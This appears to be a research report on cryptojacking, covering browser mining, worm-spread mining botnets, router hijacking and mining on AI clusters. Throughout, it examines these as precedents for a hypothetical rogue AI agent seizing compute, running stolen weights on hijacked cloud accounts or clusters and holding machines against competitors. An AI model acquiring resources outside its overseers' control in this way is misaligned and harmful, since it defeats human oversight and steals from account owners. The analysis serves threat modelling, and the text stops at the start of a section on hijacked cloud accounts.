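# Cryptojacking and cloud account hijacking as precedents for compute theft by rogue AI

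## How mining turns stolen computing power into money

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's machine or account without permission. *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities* (Huang, 2017) dates the first Bitcoin-mining malware to June 2011. The practice has since spread from infected home PCs to web browsers, company servers and hijacked cloud accounts, and since 2024 thieves have also stolen access to AI models. In every case the thieves take compute, meaning processor time, memory and network capacity.

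Cryptojacking matters to AI safety because of concern about rogue agents, AI systems that act and acquire resources outside any person's control. A rogue agent would need machines to run on, and if it had no lawful way to pay for them, it would need someone else's. Criminals have about fifteen years' experience of taking over other people's machines and keeping them, and their record is the closest large body of evidence on how such a theft might go.

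### Mining, pools and wallets

A cryptocurrency keeps its accounts in a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows by one block of transactions at a time. Computers compete for the right to add the next block, without a bank deciding which one gets it. This competition is called mining.

A Bitcoin miner's software bundles some waiting transactions with a fingerprint of the previous block and an arbitrary number. It then feeds the bundle to a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without doing it. If the result is no larger than a target that the network sets, the new block joins the chain, and the miner collects newly created coins and the fees attached to the transactions. If the result is too large, the software changes the arbitrary number and tries again. A number that works can be found only by brute force but is easy to check. In August 2017, as Huang notes, a new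 block brought its miner 12.5 bitcoins, which would have sold for about $50,000.

A miner's hash rate is the number of these calculations it does per second. Its chance of winning a block equals its share of the whole network's hash rate. The network adjusts the target so that blocks arrive at a steady pace (one every ten minutes on average, for Bitcoin) however many machines take part. Adding machines therefore splits the same number of coins more ways.

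A small miner working alone is very unlikely to find a block, so most join a mining pool, a service that combines many machines' work. The pool gives each machine a piece of the problem with a much easier target, which the machine will hit every few minutes. Each hit counts as a share. Shares are near-misses with no value to the blockchain, but they prove how much work the machine has done. When a member finds a real block, the pool divides the reward in proportion to shares. The finder cannot claim the block for itself, because the pool assembled it and the finder never saw all of its contents. Pools do not raise anyone's average income. *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* (Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues, 2018) points out that they replace rare, large payments with small, frequent ones.

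The pool sends each miner's earnings to a wallet, an address on the blockchain that only the holder of a secret key can spend from. To get ordinary money, the miner moves the coins to an exchange, sells them and withdraws the proceeds to a bank account.

Stealing the work takes very little alteration. The operators whom Huang studied ran botnets, groups of infected machines under one person's control. Many of them simply wrapped a stock mining program in a script that named a pool and the operator's own account there. The infected PC does the same calculations that an honest miner's would, and the pool credits the thief. (Pools can ban an account that looks like a botnet.)

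### Why Bitcoin shut out the PC and Monero let it back in

At first, an ordinary processor was enough to mine bitcoins. In July 2010, a user called ArtForz became the first to mine a block with a graphics card, which does many simple calculations at once. From mid-2011, others released software that let anyone do the same. By mid-2012, Eskandari and colleagues write, companies were selling chips called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), designed solely for Bitcoin's hash function, though buyers waited about a year for delivery.

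By Huang's figures, a desktop PC computes between 2 and 10 million Bitcoin hashes per second, while a dedicated mining system computes 13 trillion. Because the network makes the puzzle harder as total speed rises, every ASIC that came online reduced a PC's share of the rewards. In August 2013, a botnet of 10,000 PCs, each at the top of that range, could expect to find a block about every 16 days. At the difficulty of August 2017, the same botnet would have needed more than a thousand years on average.

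Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in April 2014, made home machines worth mining on again. Its original mining algorithm, CryptoNight, depended on memory as well as arithmetic. Each running copy constantly read and wrote to about 2 megabytes of memory, which fits in the small store of very fast memory on an ordinary processor chip. ASICs of the time could not handle that much internal memory, Eskandari and colleagues report, and the memory on graphics cards was slower. This removed most of the advantage of special hardware. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, date the growth of illicit mining from the arrival of such algorithms.

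Monero's developers have changed its algorithm several times to keep ASICs out, most recently by adopting RandomX in 2019. *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (Trail of Bits, 2019) explains that in Bitcoin-style mining the function stays fixed and only the data vary. A fixed function is the easiest kind to build into a chip. RandomX instead has the processor run randomly generated programs, which is what general-purpose processors are made to do. Its designers chose these processors because they are everywhere, so more people could take part. This also suits thieves, since nearly every machine they break into has one. Graphics cards can mine Monero too, but the Monero project rates them much less efficient.

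Monero also appeals to cryptojackers because it obscures the parties to a transaction and the amount, although researchers have found the concealment weaker than its promoters first claimed. Bitcoin's ledger, by contrast, is public, and Huang used it to add up what individual botnets had earned.

### What a machine earns

A miner's expected income follows from the rules above:

**income per day = (own hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × blocks per day × reward × coin price × (1 − pool fee)**

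Three of the formula's terms are nearly constant for Monero. Miners add a block about every two minutes, or about 720 a day. The reward has been 0.6 Monero (XMR) or slightly less per block since the end of May 2022, according to Moneropedia's *Tail Emission*. Pool fees are typically 0.5% to 1%, according to Monero.how's *How to mine Monero 2026*. The formula leaves out transaction fees, which add a small amount.

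The network's hash rate and the coin's price move daily, so take round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic: a network doing 5 billion hashes per second, a price of $300 and a pool fee of 1%. Now invent a desktop PC that does 5,000 hashes per second. Its share of the network is one millionth, and in a day it earns

0.000001 × 720 × 0.6 × $300 × 0.99 = $0.128

or about 13 cents. Ten thousand such PCs earn about $1,280 a day, or roughly $470,000 over a year if nothing changes. The true figure would be about 1% lower, because the 10,000 machines themselves add 1% to the network's hash rate and so dilute everyone's share, their owner's included. There is a ceiling as well. At these numbers the whole network earns about $130,000 a day before fees, and no quantity of stolen machines can extract more than that.

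Payments arrive irregularly. According to Monero's *How to mine on a pool with XMRig*, most pools pay only after a member finds a block and another 60 blocks have been added to the chain, which takes about two hours. On a small pool, the first payment may take days or weeks.

By the end of 2013, Bitcoin mining had become a poor source of income for botnets, even though a bitcoin cost slightly over $1,100, near its record high at the time. Using the same arithmetic, Huang calculated that a low-end PC would earn about 0.3 cents a day, and 10,000 of them about $31. Through most of 2012 and early 2013, one such PC could have earned more than a cent a day.

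### Why a thief mines where an honest miner would stop

The formula gives income, from which an honest miner has to subtract costs. Suppose the hypothetical desktop draws 100 watts while it mines, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. *Bitcoin & Gresham's Law* (Güring and Grigg, 2011) found electricity prices ranging from 12 to 26 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 12 cents, the day's power costs 29 cents, while the desktop earns 13. An owner who notices this loss of 16 cents a day switches the miner off. A thief using the same machine keeps the 13 cents while the owner pays for the power. In a similar real case, a botnet earned $8,000 from mining while its victims, by Huang's estimate, paid $20,000 for the electricity.

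The thief doesn't have to buy hardware either, because he can infect other people's computers or pay for access to ones already infected. When Huang wrote, compromised PCs in Asia sold for $5 to $10 per thousand, or at most a cent each. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found Monero miners, already disguised to evade antivirus programs, selling on underground forums for an average of $35. At the invented rates, a PC bought for one cent earns back its price within two hours.

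The threshold is even lower for an operator who already has a botnet. Huang distinguishes mining that would earn enough to pay for a botnet from mining that only covers its own small extra cost on a botnet built for something else. Spam and click fraud leave the processor mostly idle, so mining can run alongside them. An operator already running these schemes may reasonably keep mining for sums too small to justify infecting new machines.

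Güring and Grigg argued that botnets would end up owning Bitcoin mining and the currency would collapse. They reasoned that honest miners leave when the price falls below their power bill, while botnets can keep mining because their electricity is free. That did not happen, and the botnets in Huang's study together never took more than 0.4% of a day's new bitcoins. Huang could count only the operations he managed to trace, so the real share was presumably higher, but nothing suggests a takeover. Güring and Grigg had treated honest and stolen machines as roughly equal apart from the power bill, but free power mattered little once honest miners had chips a million times faster than a PC. Their argument fits Monero better, because thieves and honest miners use much the same processors to mine it.

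### Cloud accounts, and what an AI agent would do differently

A thief can use someone else's cloud account to start new machines instead of infecting existing ones one by one. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers in their data centres by the hour or the second. A customer opens an account, adds a payment method and creates keys, which are secret strings that let programs act on the account's behalf. A program with a valid key and sufficient permissions can start new machines within minutes. The provider checks the key but has no direct way of knowing who is using it.

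Quotas cap how many machines of each type an account may run at once in a given region, and they tend to be low for new customers and higher for established ones. The provider meters use as it happens but bills for it afterward, usually once a month. Someone who steals a company's key can therefore start machines up to the company's quota, and unless the company watches its spending, it may not find out until the invoice comes.

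The gap between cost and income is wider on a rented cloud server than on a home PC. If a server hashed eight times as fast as the hypothetical desktop and rented for $2 an hour, it would cost $48 a day and bring in about $1.03 from mining, so no paying customer would use it that way. A thief who leaves the bill to the account's owner earns about a dollar a day per server, has no infection to maintain, and can run hundreds of servers if the account's quota is generous.

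AI models run on the same kind of rented computing. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and providers charge a set price per million tokens read and written. A token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word. The customer's programs access the model with an API key, a secret string tied to the paying account, so anyone who steals the key can use the model without controlling any machine.

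Cryptojackers have no use for the hashes themselves, so they have to sell them through a pool, a wallet and an exchange, and someone might stop them at each step. A rogue agent might not need these intermediaries. If it had a copy of its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could load them onto the stolen server and use the output directly. It would then get the full $48 worth of computing each day. If it instead mined cryptocurrency and used the proceeds to rent a server legally, a day of mining would pay for about half an hour on an identical machine.

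Mining's one advantage for such an agent is that it works on almost any computer. A large model needs a lot of fast memory and usually several powerful graphics cards, and most of the machines that cryptojackers take have neither.

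## Mining in visitors' browsers: Coinhive, 2017 to 2019

A web page can include a program that runs on the visitor's machine, so a website can mine cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers without infecting them. Programmers tried this with Bitcoin in 2011, but home processors soon became too slow to mine it. A German company called Coinhive revived the idea on 14 September 2017, when it released a browser miner for Monero. Coinhive offered it to website owners as a way to earn money from visitors' processor time instead of showing them ads.

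Coinhive's first well-known user was the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, which ran the miner without telling its visitors. People noticed within three days of Coinhive's launch, according to a timeline compiled by Eskandari and colleagues. The site's operators responded by asking visitors whether they would rather have ads or give away a few processor cycles. Ad blockers began to block Coinhive later that week, and the first imitators appeared a few days after that.

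### How the script worked

A site owner opened an account with Coinhive and pasted a few lines of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, into the site. Those lines contained a site key, an identifier that told Coinhive which account to credit. Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2018), in *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, describe what happened when someone visited:

1. The browser fetched Coinhive's script, which typically started one background thread for each processor core.
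2. Each thread ran the hash function as WebAssembly, a low-level code that browsers execute much faster than ordinary JavaScript. It dates from 2017, which is partly why browser mining took off that year.
3. The script opened a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, to Coinhive's mining pool and sent the site key.
4. The pool sent back a job and credited the site key for each share the browser returned: 256 hashes, for instance, if one hash in 256 could be expected to meet the target.
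5. Coinhive kept 30% of the Monero mined and paid the account holder the other 70%.

Coinhive said its browser miner ran at 65% of the speed of an installed program. By default the script used the whole processor, though the site owner could set a limit. Mining stopped when the visitor closed the tab.

Site keys also concealed the money. Outsiders could see that two sites shared a key, but only Coinhive knew which wallet stood behind it.

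Coinhive sold other services on the same principle, including short web links that opened only after the visitor's browser had computed a set number of hashes. Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*, found 1.7 million of these links, a third of them created by one user. Most took under a minute to open on a laptop, but hundreds would have taken several billion years, presumably because their creators misunderstood the setting for the number of hashes.

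### How it became covert

Coinhive's original script did not ask visitors for consent, and Coinhive did not require its customers to ask either. Anyone who could add a few lines of code to a page could therefore mine on its visitors' computers, whether or not they owned the site. In October 2017 hackers put a miner on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where it ran for at least four hours.

Many sites load scripts from outside suppliers, so altering one supplier's script can be a faster way to reach them than breaking into each site. On 11 February 2018 an attacker altered the script of BrowseAloud, an accessibility tool that reads web pages aloud. About 4,200 sites that used the tool began serving a miner to their visitors, including the site of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, and sites of the National Health Service. *End-to-End Analysis of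 In-Browser Cryptojacking* (Saad, Khormali and Mohaisen, 2018) also lists the US federal judiciary among the victims.

Advertisements spread the miner in much the same way. In January 2018 YouTube showed ads containing Coinhive's miner to users in five countries for nearly a week. That August, attackers took over about 200,000 MikroTik routers and used them to insert the miner into web pages as people loaded them. As Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019) explains, this meant the attackers no longer depended on visits to any particular site.

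The largest operations relied on shared software. Bijmans, Booij and Doerr (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich*, found 10,100 sites mining without consent around the end of 2018. By matching site keys and servers, they assigned 5,733 sites to 204 campaigns. The largest campaign covered 987 WordPress sites whose themes or plug-ins contained a malicious file called "jquory.js", a name one letter different from that of the common script "jquery.js". Most site keys, however, appeared on only one site, which suggests that many owners had installed the miner themselves.

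Coinhive had little financial reason to stop any of this, since it took 30% of the proceeds regardless of who had placed the script. According to *MineSweeper*, by Konoth, Vineti and colleagues, when Coinhive terminated an abuser's key after a complaint, the affected sites reportedly went on mining and Coinhive kept all of the proceeds.

Coinhive released a version called AuthedMine in October 2017 that started mining only after the visitor agreed. Few sites adopted it. Bijmans and colleagues found it on 227 sites, compared with 10,100 that mined without asking. They had set their browser never to agree, and none of the 227 mined, so the consent step seems to have worked. Konoth and colleagues found at least four sites that carried AuthedMine but mined immediately with another script.

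The most likely reason for the poor uptake is that AuthedMine suited almost no site owners. Those willing to mine secretly could still use the original script and avoid losing visitors to a consent prompt, and honest owners could usually earn more from advertising. Musch and colleagues compared mining and advertising income for Pornhub, a video site with 81 million visitors a day who stayed about ten minutes each. Mining on all of their machines would have earned about $50,000 a day at May 2018 prices, while a single ad per visit, at a typical $1 per thousand views, would have earned $81,000.

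Sites with shorter visits earned far less. Eskandari and colleagues obtained figures from a company that ran Coinhive on 11,000 parked domains, which are web addresses with no real content. In about three months, the company earned $7.69 from 105,580 visits averaging 24 seconds, or 7 cents per thousand visits. Segura (2018), in a talk at the Virus Bulletin security conference, noted that some advertising networks ran ads and Coinhive together.

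### How many sites mined

Published counts of mining sites differ widely. Most of the studies used Alexa's ranking of the million most popular websites but examined the sites in different ways.

| Study | Date | What was examined | Mining sites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskandari and colleagues | December 2017 | Search engine for web page code, queried for Coinhive's file name | 30,611 |
| Konoth and colleagues | March 2018 | Alexa's top million, front page and three inner pages | 1,735 (0.18%) |
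| Rüth and colleagues | 2018 | Front pages of 137 million .com, .net and .org domains and the Alexa list, checked against a blocklist | Under 0.08% |
| Rüth and colleagues | May 2018 | Alexa's top million, front pages run in a browser | 737 (0.08%) |
| Musch and colleagues | May 2018 | Alexa's top million, front pages run in a browser | 1,939 (0.19%, or 1 in 500) |
| Bijmans and colleagues | December 2018 to January 2019 | Alexa's top million, front page and one inner page | 648 (0.065%) |
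| Bijmans and colleagues | January to April 2019 | Random sample of 48.9 million domains | 5,190 (0.011%) |

The choice of sites matters most. Bijmans and colleagues found mining almost six times as common on Alexa's list as in their random sample of the web. That makes sense, because a miner on a site without visitors earns nothing. (The random survey also ran for almost four weeks after Coinhive had stopped, which must have lowered its count somewhat.)

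Unlike running a page, searching its text counts scripts that no longer work and misses miners under other names. Blocklists, which rely on the same kind of matching, missed most of them. The figure of 30,611 is therefore the number of pages that mentioned Coinhive's file, and nobody checked how many of them were mining.

The count also depends on how far into a site the researchers looked. Of the 1,735 sites that Konoth and colleagues identified, 744 mined only on inner pages, typically once the visitor started a video. They would have found only 991, or 0.10%, if they had checked just the front pages.

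The gap between Musch's 1,939 sites and Rüth's 737 is the hardest to explain, because both teams loaded the front pages of sites from the same ranking in Chrome in the same month. Rüth and colleagues recognised miners by comparing their WebAssembly with known samples, while Musch and colleagues looked for a single function that kept the processor busy for 30 seconds. But even before classifying any code, Musch's team had found WebAssembly on at least 2,477 sites and Rüth's on 796. Rüth's browser spent less time on each page, so it probably left many pages before the miner had loaded.

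Saad and colleagues studied 5,703 mining sites taken from two published lists, so their work describes what kinds of sites carried miners but not how common such sites were. A fair estimate is that one or two in a thousand popular sites carried miners in the spring of 2018.

### What Coinhive earned

The number of sites running Coinhive is a poor guide to its income, which depends on how many people visit and how long they stay. Monero's ledger does not show who receives a block reward, so Rüth and colleagues used the jobs that Coinhive handed out to identify which rewards went to Coinhive.

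Every Monero block contains a list of transactions, including the one that pays the miner. A hash called the Merkle root summarises the list, and changing any transaction changes the root. A pool has to include the root in the jobs it sends to its members. The researchers connected to all 32 of Coinhive's servers, posed as miners and requested a new job every half second. Whenever a new block joined the chain, they computed its root and compared it with those in the jobs they had collected. A match meant that Coinhive had mined the block.

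Over four weeks in the spring of 2018, Coinhive mined a median of 8.5 blocks a day, or 1.18% of the daily total of about 720. The whole network was then computing 462 million hashes per second, so Coinhive's share was about 5.5 million. Assuming that each browser computed 20 to 100 hashes per second, the researchers estimated that 58,000 to 292,000 browsers were mining at any given moment. These figures are lower bounds because the team's equipment sometimes failed and could have missed blocks.

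The blocks brought in 1,271 XMR over the four weeks. At $120 a coin, the price when Rüth and colleagues wrote, the sum is

1,271 × $120 = $152,520

or about $150,000, of which Coinhive's 30% was some $46,000. Divided among the browsers, it comes to between roughly $0.50 and $2.60 for each one mining around the clock for four weeks.

Visitors to the mining sites in Musch's study stayed for about three minutes on average, so a site needed about 480 visits a day to equal one browser mining around the clock. On that basis, a thousand visits earned between 4 and 20 cents before Coinhive's cut.

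Estimates for individual sites are similarly low. Musch and colleagues put the average at $5.80 a day, with Monero at $225. Konoth and colleagues, who assumed slower machines, estimated $111 a month, and about half of the sites they studied earned less than $10. A few earned much more. One video player, embedded in 139 streaming sites, may have earned its operator $31,000 a month, because people leave the page open while they watch films.

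Browsers would be an even worse source of computing for a rogue agent trying to run itself. Mining can work in three-minute visits because each hash is independent and a job is only a few hundred characters long. An AI model would have to be downloaded before it could run. Even a very small one, with a gigabyte of weights, would take 160 seconds to download over a 50-megabit-per-second connection, and by then the average visitor is about to leave.

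### Why Coinhive closed, and whether browser mining ended with it

On 26 February 2019 Coinhive announced that mining would stop on 8 March and that the service would go offline at the end of April. It said the project "isn't economically viable anymore" (quoted in Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues, 2020, *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*). Coinhive blamed a fall of up to 85% in Monero's price over the previous year and changes to Monero's rules that had cut into its mining.

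The fall in Monero's price alone would have hurt Coinhive. Monero had peaked at about $400 at the start of 2018, and an 85% fall from there leaves $60. At that price, if Coinhive had still been mining 1,271 XMR every four weeks, its share would have fallen to about $23,000, from which it had to pay for servers and staff.

Later in 2019, Varlioglu and colleagues rechecked 2,770 sites that another team had found mining in early 2018. Of these, 99% had stopped and 24 were still mining. Those 24 sites used eight different mining scripts, and a search for the scripts found them on 632 sites. The researchers concluded that browser mining continued but had lost much of its appeal.

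Most of that 99% decline happened while Coinhive was still operating. Bijmans and colleagues had visited the same list on 12 February 2019, two weeks before the announcement, and found only 340 sites still mining. The number of infected sites on any such list also falls as owners clean them up, and revisiting an old list cannot reveal new infections.

Fresh surveys avoid that problem, and they also suggest an early decline. Konoth and colleagues found 1,735 mining sites among Alexa's top million in March 2018. Bijmans and colleagues, using a modified version of the same software, found 648 around the end of the year. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the later survey covered fewer inner pages and used a stricter test of active mining. But Bijmans and colleagues also had traffic records from a large network operator, in which connections to mining services fell from the summer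 of 2018 onward.

The closure did cause a sharp drop of its own. Coinhive had been on about three quarters of the sites that Bijmans and colleagues were following, and mining on those sites collapsed in March. Few sites switched to another service, though rival scripts increased slightly at the end of April, when Coinhive's files disappeared and pages began to show errors. Bijmans and colleagues take the lack of switching as a sign that many owners had never known about the miner and so had no reason to replace it.

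That accounts for the owners but not for the attackers, who could have changed the script wherever they still had access. Rivals were ready to take their business, including CoinImp, which was already handling more than twice Coinhive's traffic in December 2018. If browser mining had still paid well, losing one supplier should have interrupted it only briefly. The loss of Coinhive explains why so many sites stopped mining in the same month, but the shrinking margin better explains why they did not start again.

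In May 2019 Malwarebytes was still finding the browser miner CoinImp on file-sharing sites and miners on hacked routers, though on far fewer routers than the year before. Bijmans and colleagues expected mining on individual websites to keep declining, and organised criminals to look for ways to reach more machines at once.

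## Mining botnets spread by worms and server exploits

A miner installed on a machine can run until someone removes it, whereas a browser miner stops when the visitor closes the tab. Criminals who can break into many machines at once therefore have a much steadier source of hashes. They often get in through a software flaw that the owners have not patched.

### How one flaw becomes a botnet

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It tries network addresses until it finds a computer with a flaw it can exploit, then installs a copy that starts its own search.

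Suppose a worm is searching for 500,000 vulnerable computers scattered at random among the 4.3 billion addresses of IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. About one try in 8,600 finds a vulnerable computer. An infected machine making ten tries a second would find about 100 in a day, or one every 14 minutes. Because each newly infected machine immediately starts searching too, the worm could reach nearly all 500,000 within about five hours. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new victims. Once it has infected half of the vulnerable computers, half of those it finds are already infected.

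Several mining botnets spread using EternalBlue, attack code allegedly developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by the Shadow Brokers on 14 April 2017. It exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing that lets an attacker run programs on a computer without a password. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many owners had not installed it. On 12 May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, ransomware that locked files around the world.

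### Adylkuzz and WannaMine

A mining campaign called Adylkuzz was already using the same flaw. It began no later than 2 May, and possibly on 24 April, according to *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* by the security company Proofpoint. Cisco's security research group, Talos, also dates it before WannaCry. Proofpoint's researchers found it by accident when they connected a vulnerable lab machine to the internet, expecting WannaCry to infect it. Within 20 minutes, the machine was mining Monero for Adylkuzz. They repeated the test several times with the same result.

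Once installed, Adylkuzz blocked the file-sharing traffic through which it had entered. The flaw remained, but other attackers could no longer reach it. Proofpoint suggested that Adylkuzz may therefore have limited the spread of WannaCry, which is plausible, though nobody measured the effect. The block also stopped people from using their shared folders, and several large organisations apparently mistook the problem for WannaCry.

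Adylkuzz's operators scanned for victims from more than 20 servers of their own, so it was not strictly a worm. Three of its payment addresses had received a total of about $43,000 by mid-May, and Proofpoint expected to find many more addresses.

WannaMine, a Monero miner, spread from victim to victim. According to CrowdStrike's *WannaMine Cryptomining* (2018), it first collected passwords from the infected machine and tried them on others in the same network, using the EternalBlue exploit only where the passwords failed. A patched computer could therefore still be infected if an unpatched computer on the network held a password that worked on both.

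The damage could be much greater than a higher electricity bill. One CrowdStrike client reported that the miner used so much processing power that nearly all of the client's systems became unusable. Other companies could not operate for days or weeks.

### Smominru

Smominru, also known as MyKings, is the largest EternalBlue mining botnet on record. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes the botnet as of early 2018. Proofpoint and two partners redirected some of its control addresses to their own server, a technique called sinkholing, and counted the machines that connected. They found more than 526,000 Windows computers, most of them probably servers, with the largest numbers in Russia, India and Taiwan.

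The operators had mined about 8,900 XMR by then, worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million. The botnet was bringing in roughly 24 XMR a day, or $8,500 at that week's prices. Each machine therefore earned

$8,500 ÷ 526,000 = $0.016

or 1.6 cents a day. This is far below what analysts expected of a mining botnet at the time. SecurityWeek cites an estimate by Talos that 1,000 infected machines would earn $90,000 a year, which comes to about 25 cents per machine per day.

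Much of the gap probably comes from how the machines were counted. A sinkhole registers every computer that contacts it, including those that are switched off half the day or too busy to mine, and it can count a computer twice if its address changes. Coinhive mined about 45 XMR a day in the spring of 2018, nearly twice as much as Smominru, with at most an estimated 292,000 browsers working at any moment. Monero's network had changed in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of Smominru's 526,000 machines contributed very little. Machine counts would likely also overstate how much computing power a rogue agent could gather from a botnet.

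Proofpoint asked MineXMR, the pool that the Smominru botnet used, to ban the operators' payment address, and the pool did so after several days. The operators registered new control addresses and resumed mining at the same pool under a new wallet. They recovered about two thirds of their former hash rate and seem to have lost control of the remaining machines.

Eighteen months later the botnet was still growing. Researchers at the security company Guardicore gained access to one of the attackers' servers, which held a log of every victim. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) reports that Smominru infected 90,000 machines in August 2019, at a rate of 4,700 a day. A full month at that rate would give about 146,000, so the daily figure may include repeat infections. China, Taiwan, Russia, Brazil and the United States each had several thousand victims.

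Most of the machines were small servers with one to four processor cores, and only about 200 had more than eight. The infections were spread over more than 4,900 networks. The worst-hit network belonged to an Italian healthcare provider and had only 65 infected machines. Even a very large botnet of this kind consists mainly of weak computers in small groups, which suits mining but would be awkward for running a large AI model.

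Income had fallen much further than the number of machines, mainly because Monero had become cheaper. Sophos (2019) put it at about $300 a day in December. If the botnet still had around 90,000 machines, each was earning about a third of a cent a day. Sophos gives the botnet's lifetime earnings as about 9,000 XMR, but that figure is almost certainly out of date. It is only 100 XMR more than Proofpoint had counted nearly two years earlier, when the botnet was mining 100 XMR every four or five days.

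### Routers: many users through one device

A router passes traffic between a local network and the internet, so an attacker who controls one can alter what everyone behind it receives. The attack on MikroTik routers in 2018 worked this way. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Booij, 2019) describes the attack in detail, drawing on research also presented in *Just the tip of the iceberg* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr).

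When someone behind an infected router opened an unencrypted web page, the router sent back its own page, which contained a miner and displayed the requested site inside it. The site looked and worked as usual, and because the visitor's clicks changed only the inner page, the miner kept running while they browsed. A home router might give the attacker a handful of computers, but MikroTik uses the same operating system in internet providers' large routers, which can each carry traffic for many customers.

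The researchers combined regular scans of the whole internet with traffic records from a large network operator. Between July 2018 and April 2019 they found mining scripts on 1.4 million routers, about 70% of all MikroTik devices worldwide. As many as 460,618 were infected at the same time.

Attackers did not need much skill to find the routers. In 54% of cases where a mining account first appeared on a router, the device was already listed on Shodan, a public search engine for internet-connected devices. Nearly all the routers mining for the most profitable account came from such lists, and they never numbered more than 13,815 at once.

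Booij estimated that the ten most profitable accounts together earned more than $1.2 million a month, about 30 times an earlier estimate for mining on websites. That is probably too high. Based on Coinhive's share of the blocks in spring 2018, all miners worldwide were producing about 108,000 XMR every four weeks, worth some $9.9 million at about $92 a coin, the average price in the last five months of the year. The ten accounts would have needed roughly 11% of this output, whereas Coinhive and all its customers had mined 1.18%. The estimate treats web connections as visits, and a single page can open several connections, so the method may have counted the same visitor many times.

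### ShadowRay: clusters built for AI

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, Oligo Security, 2025) describes a campaign against servers running Ray, an open-source program that divides AI work among many computers. Unlike the botnets above, this campaign reached hardware suited to large AI models.

Ray accepts jobs over the network and runs them on a cluster of computers. In the affected setups, it does not check who sent the job. Its developers consider this a design choice, because they intend Ray for closed networks, and they have never issued a patch for it. Many users still connect Ray to the open internet. Oligo counted a few thousand exposed servers when it first reported attacks in March 2024, and more than 200,000 in November 2025. Some of those are decoys set up by researchers, and Oligo does not say how many of the rest the attackers had taken over.

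The attackers submitted their miner as an ordinary job and had Ray's scheduler run it on every machine in the cluster. They also used captured clusters to search for new ones. One victim's cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers looked especially for Nvidia A100 graphics cards, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour each, and they hid the miner's use of the cards from Ray's monitoring page.

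The attackers could have taken more than processor time, since one server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, AI models and datasets. A rogue agent that broke into such a cluster would find hardware suited to running a large model, and perhaps the weights of other models. Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude from the style and comments of the attack code that a language model wrote parts of it, but they do not suggest that an AI system was running the campaign.

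Efforts to shut down the botnet had little lasting effect. The attackers distributed their software through GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code, until GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours.

### Why miners evict one another

Two miners on one processor each earn less than they would alone, so miners often remove their rivals. Smominru deleted other groups' programs and scheduled tasks, changed the passwords on their hidden accounts and blocked the network ports they might return through. The ShadowRay attackers shut down competing miners and cut off access to several mining pools, but spared any process connected to their own pool. Kinsing, 8220 and TeamTNT, three groups that attack Linux servers, are known for similar methods.

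Deleting a rival's miner takes a few lines of code, so it would be worth doing even if many vulnerable machines were still untouched. Eviction alone therefore does not prove that vulnerable machines are scarce. The router study gives better evidence. Mining had reached 70% of all MikroTik devices, and 55% of the infected routers carried keys from more than one account over time. Some of those changes were one operator switching accounts, but at least one large campaign took nearly all of its routers from others.

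Each flaw exposes a limited number of machines, which shrinks as owners patch and grows when people connect new vulnerable ones, as they did with Ray. A rogue agent relying on the same flaws would have to compete for these machines with criminals who already remove any unfamiliar program that uses a lot of processor time. The ShadowRay scripts, for example, looked for processes using more than 25% of the processor, and a running AI model could easily exceed that.

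### How long infections outlast the patch

Botnets went on finding victims long after a fix was available.

| Flaw | Patch released | Later activity | Time since patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | March 2017 | Smominru at 526,000 machines, early 2018 | About 10 months |
| EternalBlue | March 2017 | New outbreak of WannaMine, 2018 | About 18 months |
| EternalBlue | March 2017 | Smominru infects 90,000 machines, August 2019 | 29 months |
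| MikroTik | April 2018 | 460,618 routers infected at once, December 2018 | 8 months |
| Ray | None | ShadowRay 2.0, November 2025 | No patch |

The Smominru figures somewhat overstate the effect of missing patches, because the botnet also got into machines by guessing weak passwords. But 85% of the machines it infected in August 2019 ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, old versions that EternalBlue can exploit.

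The attackers' servers can last just as long. In *WannaMine Cryptominer that uses EternalBlue still active*, Serper found that some of the servers behind the 2018 outbreak were still running more than a year after security researchers had published their addresses. Serper wrote to the hosting companies but had received no answer by publication.

Individual infections tend to be much shorter. *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, a thesis that shares its title with the study of mining websites, reports that half of the infected routers were patched within 18 days, while 30% of infections lasted more than 50 days. To keep 100,000 routers, an operator would have had to replace about 50,000 in the first 18 days, or nearly 2,800 a day. A miner is small and quick to reinstall, but an AI agent running on such machines would have to copy its weights to each replacement, which can take up hundreds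 of gigabytes for a large model.

Removing a miner achieves little if the machine stays vulnerable. Harpaz found that Smominru had reinfected a quarter of its victims, presumably because their owners had removed the miner without fixing the flaw or changing the weak password.

A botnet can also shrink abruptly. In late January 2019, the number of infected MikroTik routers fell from 440,254 to 67,934 within three days, across all countries and mining accounts. Researchers looked for a coordinated clean-up to explain the drop and found none.

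## Mining on hijacked cloud accounts

Someone with access to a cloud account can order new machines, whereas a worm has to find each machine it infects. Thieves obtain cloud computing for mining in three ways: they install a miner on a server that a customer already rents, start new servers on a customer's account, or open their own accounts and never pay.
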